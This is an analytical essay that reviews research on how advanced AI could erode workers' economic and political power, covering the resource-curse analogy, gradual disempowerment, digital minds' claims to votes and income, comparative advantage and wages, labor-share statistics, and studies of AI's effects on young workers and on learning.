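Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. A large shift from taxes on wages to taxes on AI companies would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

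But oil states differ greatly. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Each country had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

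Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats to their power. A ruler who fears an uprising may buy support with hospitals and schools. Surveillance is especially important to this argument because a ruler who can stop an uprising before it starts has less reason to be generous.

Norway did well because it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, although Norway still needed its people to staff the civil service and the army, and a state with very capable AI might not.

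The comparison with oil is also imperfect because an oil state can sell to foreigners and ignore its own citizens' purchasing power. AI companies earn much of their money from firms that sell to ordinary consumers, so impoverishing those consumers would hurt the companies. Drago and Laine reply that an economy could eventually serve mainly the projects of governments, companies and very rich people. That is possible, but it would require AI to replace labor far more completely than it has so far.

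### Fewer reasons to learn

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways centralized economic power can become political power. Large companies can lobby more effectively. Companies whose AI answers questions and summarizes the news can influence what the public hears about. The third and slowest way is through education. If AI reduces the reward for learning, people may learn less, and education and civic skills are correlated with political participation and stable democracy.

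Expectations alone could start this process. Suppose a degree costs $100,000, including lost wages, and raises a graduate's pay by $10,000 a year for 40 years. That is an excellent investment if the premium lasts. A student who thinks AI will eliminate the premium after eight years would expect only $80,000 in extra pay, less than the degree costs, and might not enroll.

Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. Firms also stop training people for work they expect to automate, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives them another reason to automate. The forecast could therefore come true partly because people believed it.

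Brynjolfsson and Hitzig treat the effect on civic life as an open question. Technology can raise the reward for some skills while lowering it for others, and people also study for reasons besides pay. A citizen who never needs to write a report at work may still want to know whether a politician's figures make sense.

### Whether the loss would feed on itself

Kulveit and colleagues call the whole process gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any rebellion by machines. A company replaces staff because its competitors do, a government automates its offices to save money, and each decision makes institutions a little less dependent on people. The companies can then spend their growing profits lobbying for rules that help them automate further.

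People whose knowledge is no longer scarce could lose power in relative or absolute terms. In relative disempowerment, they may live well, perhaps on investments or a basic income, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because machines or their owners outbid them for land, energy and materials. Economic growth would look healthy in both cases.

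When one institution protects people from another, they can become dependent on their protector. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People who once supported the government with their taxes would then rely on it for money, which would give it leverage over them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organized opposition. The account's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also produce unions, protest movements and political backlash. He expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to cause conflict that could slow, redirect or reverse its adoption.

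Jedlička's objection is a convincing argument that disempowerment is not inevitable. It gives less reason to expect that people will avoid it, because opponents need some way to make others listen. A strike, for example, works only if the employer needs the strikers. If AI does weaken labor, workers could resist much more effectively before it replaces them than afterward, but rising wages in the meantime might make resistance seem unnecessary.

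### Digital minds with votes

People might also have to share their political rights. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers machine minds whose interests matter morally, as a person's do. It isn't obvious whether any current AI system qualifies, but if some future systems do, ordinary principles of fairness would have surprising results.

A population of one million digital minds that doubled every month through copying would roughly equal the human population after 13 months. If each mind had a vote, they would soon control elections, and through them taxes and property law.

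A basic income would face the same problem. A country that divides $1 trillion equally among 100 million people gives each person $10,000. If 900 million digital minds also have an equal claim, each share falls to $1,000. That might be far too little for a person, though plenty for a digital mind.

Dividing the money according to need might not help people. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Fast hardware could widen this gap by fitting many years of experience into one calendar year.

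Shulman and Bostrom look for rules that people would accept if they could copy themselves as easily as digital minds can. The creator of a new mind might have to post a bond large enough to support it, or obtain one of a limited number of permits. A creator might also have to share one vote with all the copies, so that a million copies would bring no extra political power. In their later paper, they conclude that if people can mass-produce minds to support any cause, a democracy must either limit the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

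They also propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. This could be nearly ideal for the digital minds and still very good for people if the economy grew enormously. It would have to grow 10,000-fold for humanity's 0.01% to equal everything the world produces now. Their later paper suggests higher minimums, such as 10% of accessible resources for existing humanity.

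These rules would be easier to adopt before large populations of digital minds existed. Enforcing them would still be difficult because people would be the smaller and slower group. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that support the arrangement, but they acknowledge that engineering someone's consent raises its own ethical problems.

### Comparative advantage

The principle of comparative advantage is economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work where its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage is smallest.

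| | Contracts checked per hour | Pages translated per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 50 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

In the time the machine takes to translate a page, it could check two contracts, while the person could check only half a contract in the time she takes. Both she and the machine's owner therefore gain if they trade one translated page for one checked contract. In an hour, she can translate two pages and get two contracts checked in return, instead of checking one herself. The owner gets those two pages in exchange for checking two contracts, whereas translating them by machine would take the time needed to check four.

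But the owner won't pay more for her two pages than it would cost to translate them on the machine, which takes only 2.4 minutes. Her maximum wage therefore depends on the machine's hourly price.

| Price of a machine hour | Maximum human wage per hour | Income from 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $20.00 | $40,000 |
| $50 | $2.00 | $4,000 |
| $10 | $0.40 | $800 |

If food and housing cost $15,000 a year, she can live on her wages only while a machine hour costs at least $187.50. Below that price, comparative advantage still guarantees that she gains from trade, but the gains don't cover her living costs.

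A shortage of chips or electricity keeps machine hours expensive and protects human wages. But companies have reason to build more machines as long as the machines earn more than they cost. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this expansion could push wages down toward the cost of running a digital mind. Cheap machines might also reduce the cost of living, though they would do less to lower the price of goods that depend on scarce land.

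Drago and Laine quote an estimate that wages have roughly a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The estimate is a personal guess, and its author accepts that AI may keep making human work more valuable for some time. Comparative advantage probably gives people good reason to expect useful work during a long transition, but little reason to expect good wages afterwards.

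### The orangutan objection

The Foresight Institute authors hope to protect people with rules that make all dealings between humans and AI voluntary. One objection is that voluntary trade has been good for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, such as moving easily through a forest canopy, but people clear the forest for palm oil instead of buying their services.

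Trade helps a weaker party only if the two sides can make an agreement, the gain is worth the trouble, and the stronger side can't just take what it wants. Orangutans fail the first condition because they can't sign a contract or defend a title to land in court. People can do both, and they also have the chance to write the rules before much more capable agents arrive. The Foresight paper makes a similar point.

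The objection still applies where the rules permit people to lose. A company could legally outbid a town for its water, much as a developer can buy a forest from its human owner. People can also agree to deals they cannot judge. A rule against such deals would require someone to decide what is good for people, which voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

### Living on capital

People who own shares in the machines could do without wages. Norway's oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each resident. A 3% annual return provides about $9,000 per person each year without reducing the principal. A US fund of the same size per person would need about $100 trillion.

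Private ownership would leave many people out. The bottom half of American households own only about 2.5% of household wealth, so rising share prices do little for them. A public fund could spread ownership more widely. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention such funds among the proposals for sharing the gains from AI, along with paying people for the data they contribute, which would give workers some income from the expertise that companies capture.

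Drago and Laine doubt that governments will choose large-scale redistribution. They cite the historian Walter Scheidel's *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the major reductions in inequality to war, revolution, state collapse and plague. But a fund created early could work differently, because it would give people a claim on future growth instead of taking existing fortunes.

Property also needs protection for as long as people depend on it, so people who live off capital rely on the law as workers rely on an employer. Bostrom and Shulman note that faster change could make this protection harder to maintain. If a society expropriated property once every 100 years, and AI made political events move 100 times faster, owners might face an expropriation every year. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that people would need exceptionally stable institutions.

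### Votes without economic power

Retired people keep political influence after they stop working, which shows that power doesn't come only from usefulness to the economy. In most rich countries they receive pensions and medical care, and politicians who try to cut these benefits risk losing elections.

The example has limits because even selfish workers have reasons to support pensions. Most expect to retire, and retired people have children who work. In a fully automated economy, the people paying for benefits might be a few owners who never expect to need them. Elections would protect everyone else only if officials, courts and security forces kept obeying the results.

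Voting also guarantees less influence than it appears to. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Gilens and Page, who found that US policy followed the preferences of economic elites and organized groups more closely than those of average citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue while AI systems drafted the laws, advised the politicians and ran government offices. A legislature could reduce that risk by keeping people in some positions, such as judge and military commander, but those people would need enough time and expertise to disagree with AI advice.

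### Paying for a human being

Many people want a human teacher, judge or therapist even if a machine can do the job just as well. Drago and Laine accept that this demand may last but ask who would pay for it. Parents may prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has less reason to fund the school.

In a much richer economy, rich customers could support a lot of human work even if they had only a weak preference for services provided by people. Suppose the economy were ten times as large as today's, and owners of capital received 90% of the income and spent 5% of their share on human services. That spending would equal 45% of today's total income, nearly as much as all employees in the United States earn now.

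Those workers could keep an income but would have little power, because they would depend on their customers' tastes. If the owners lost interest in live musicians, the musicians could not threaten to withhold anything the economy needed.

### Labor's share of income

US workers are already receiving a smaller share of income. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. This year is on track to be the only one since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

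The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. This measure excludes government and farms and includes an estimate for self-employed people's work. The two levels are therefore not directly comparable, but both are record lows.

Most of the fall in labor's share on the Bureau's measure came before current AI. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that it had averaged 55.6% this decade. The drop to that average makes up about three-quarters of the decline since 2000. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis, quoted in Jayakumar's *The Record Divide Between Corporate Profits and Worker Pay* (2026), found that in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, labor's share had already reached its lowest level since the Great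 Depression.

The decline has continued since. The FRED database page *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share was 1.6% lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a drop of just under one percentage point.

Other causes could explain much of this. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the forces behind the long decline. Economists quoted by S&P Global (2026) think AI has contributed since the pandemic, because companies have spent heavily on data centers and put off hiring. Gregory Daco of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon considers AI less important. Shopifreaks' *Workers' share of US income falls to a record low of 52.8%* (2026) reports his view that the productivity gains mostly predate AI and come from a decade of automation, other capital spending and slower hiring after companies had taken on too many people.

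The data-center boom can also lower the 49.6% figure for reasons that have little to do with bargaining. Gross income includes the money companies need to replace worn-out equipment. A company with $100 billion of chips that last five years has to earn $20 billion a year just to replace them, and that $20 billion counts as income to capital even though it makes nobody richer.

Workers can buy more even as their share of national income falls, for example if national income grows by 5% and their pay by 3%. Labor's share also combines a cashier's wages with the salary of a highly paid AI researcher, so it can't show which workers have lost bargaining power. Comparing similar industries that adopted AI at different times would be a better test than the national figure.

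### Jobs that AI can do

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data from the largest US payroll company to compare employment in occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

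One suggested explanation is that young workers rely mainly on what they learned from books and courses, which is the knowledge AI has absorbed most easily, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge that nobody has recorded. If so, the advantage of experienced workers may shrink as companies record more of what these workers do.

Interest rates rose at about the same time, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Both would hit young software developers hard. Adjusting for firm-wide events removes some of this effect, but not if companies that needed to save money stopped hiring beginners specifically in these occupations.

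A Danish study found much less change. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their jobs. Chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours, and the results ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But an average can hide losses among the youngest workers, and the study covered only the first two years after ChatGPT's release.

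Both studies are more than a year old, so they measured jobs before today's agents could complete a day's work alone. Together they suggest that early harm fell mainly on beginners rather than on all exposed workers. That could weaken everyone's position later, since a firm that hires no beginners will eventually have few experts.

### Learning with AI

A related worry is that people who rely on AI will fail to learn for themselves. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, giving nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly change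 exam scores.

A well-designed AI tutor can improve learning. In a Harvard physics course, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a class built around active exercises. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and in less time. The experiment covered only two lessons and 194 students. The teachers had carefully prepared the tutor with worked solutions, and students could work at their own pace, so either may explain some of the gain.

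Because both experiments controlled who used AI and when, they provide better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between students who chose to use it and students who didn't. But they measure how well people learn when a teacher asks them to, not whether they will bother to learn once a skill no longer pays. What young people choose to study and how much firms spend on training would be better evidence of that, although a weak job market can change both.
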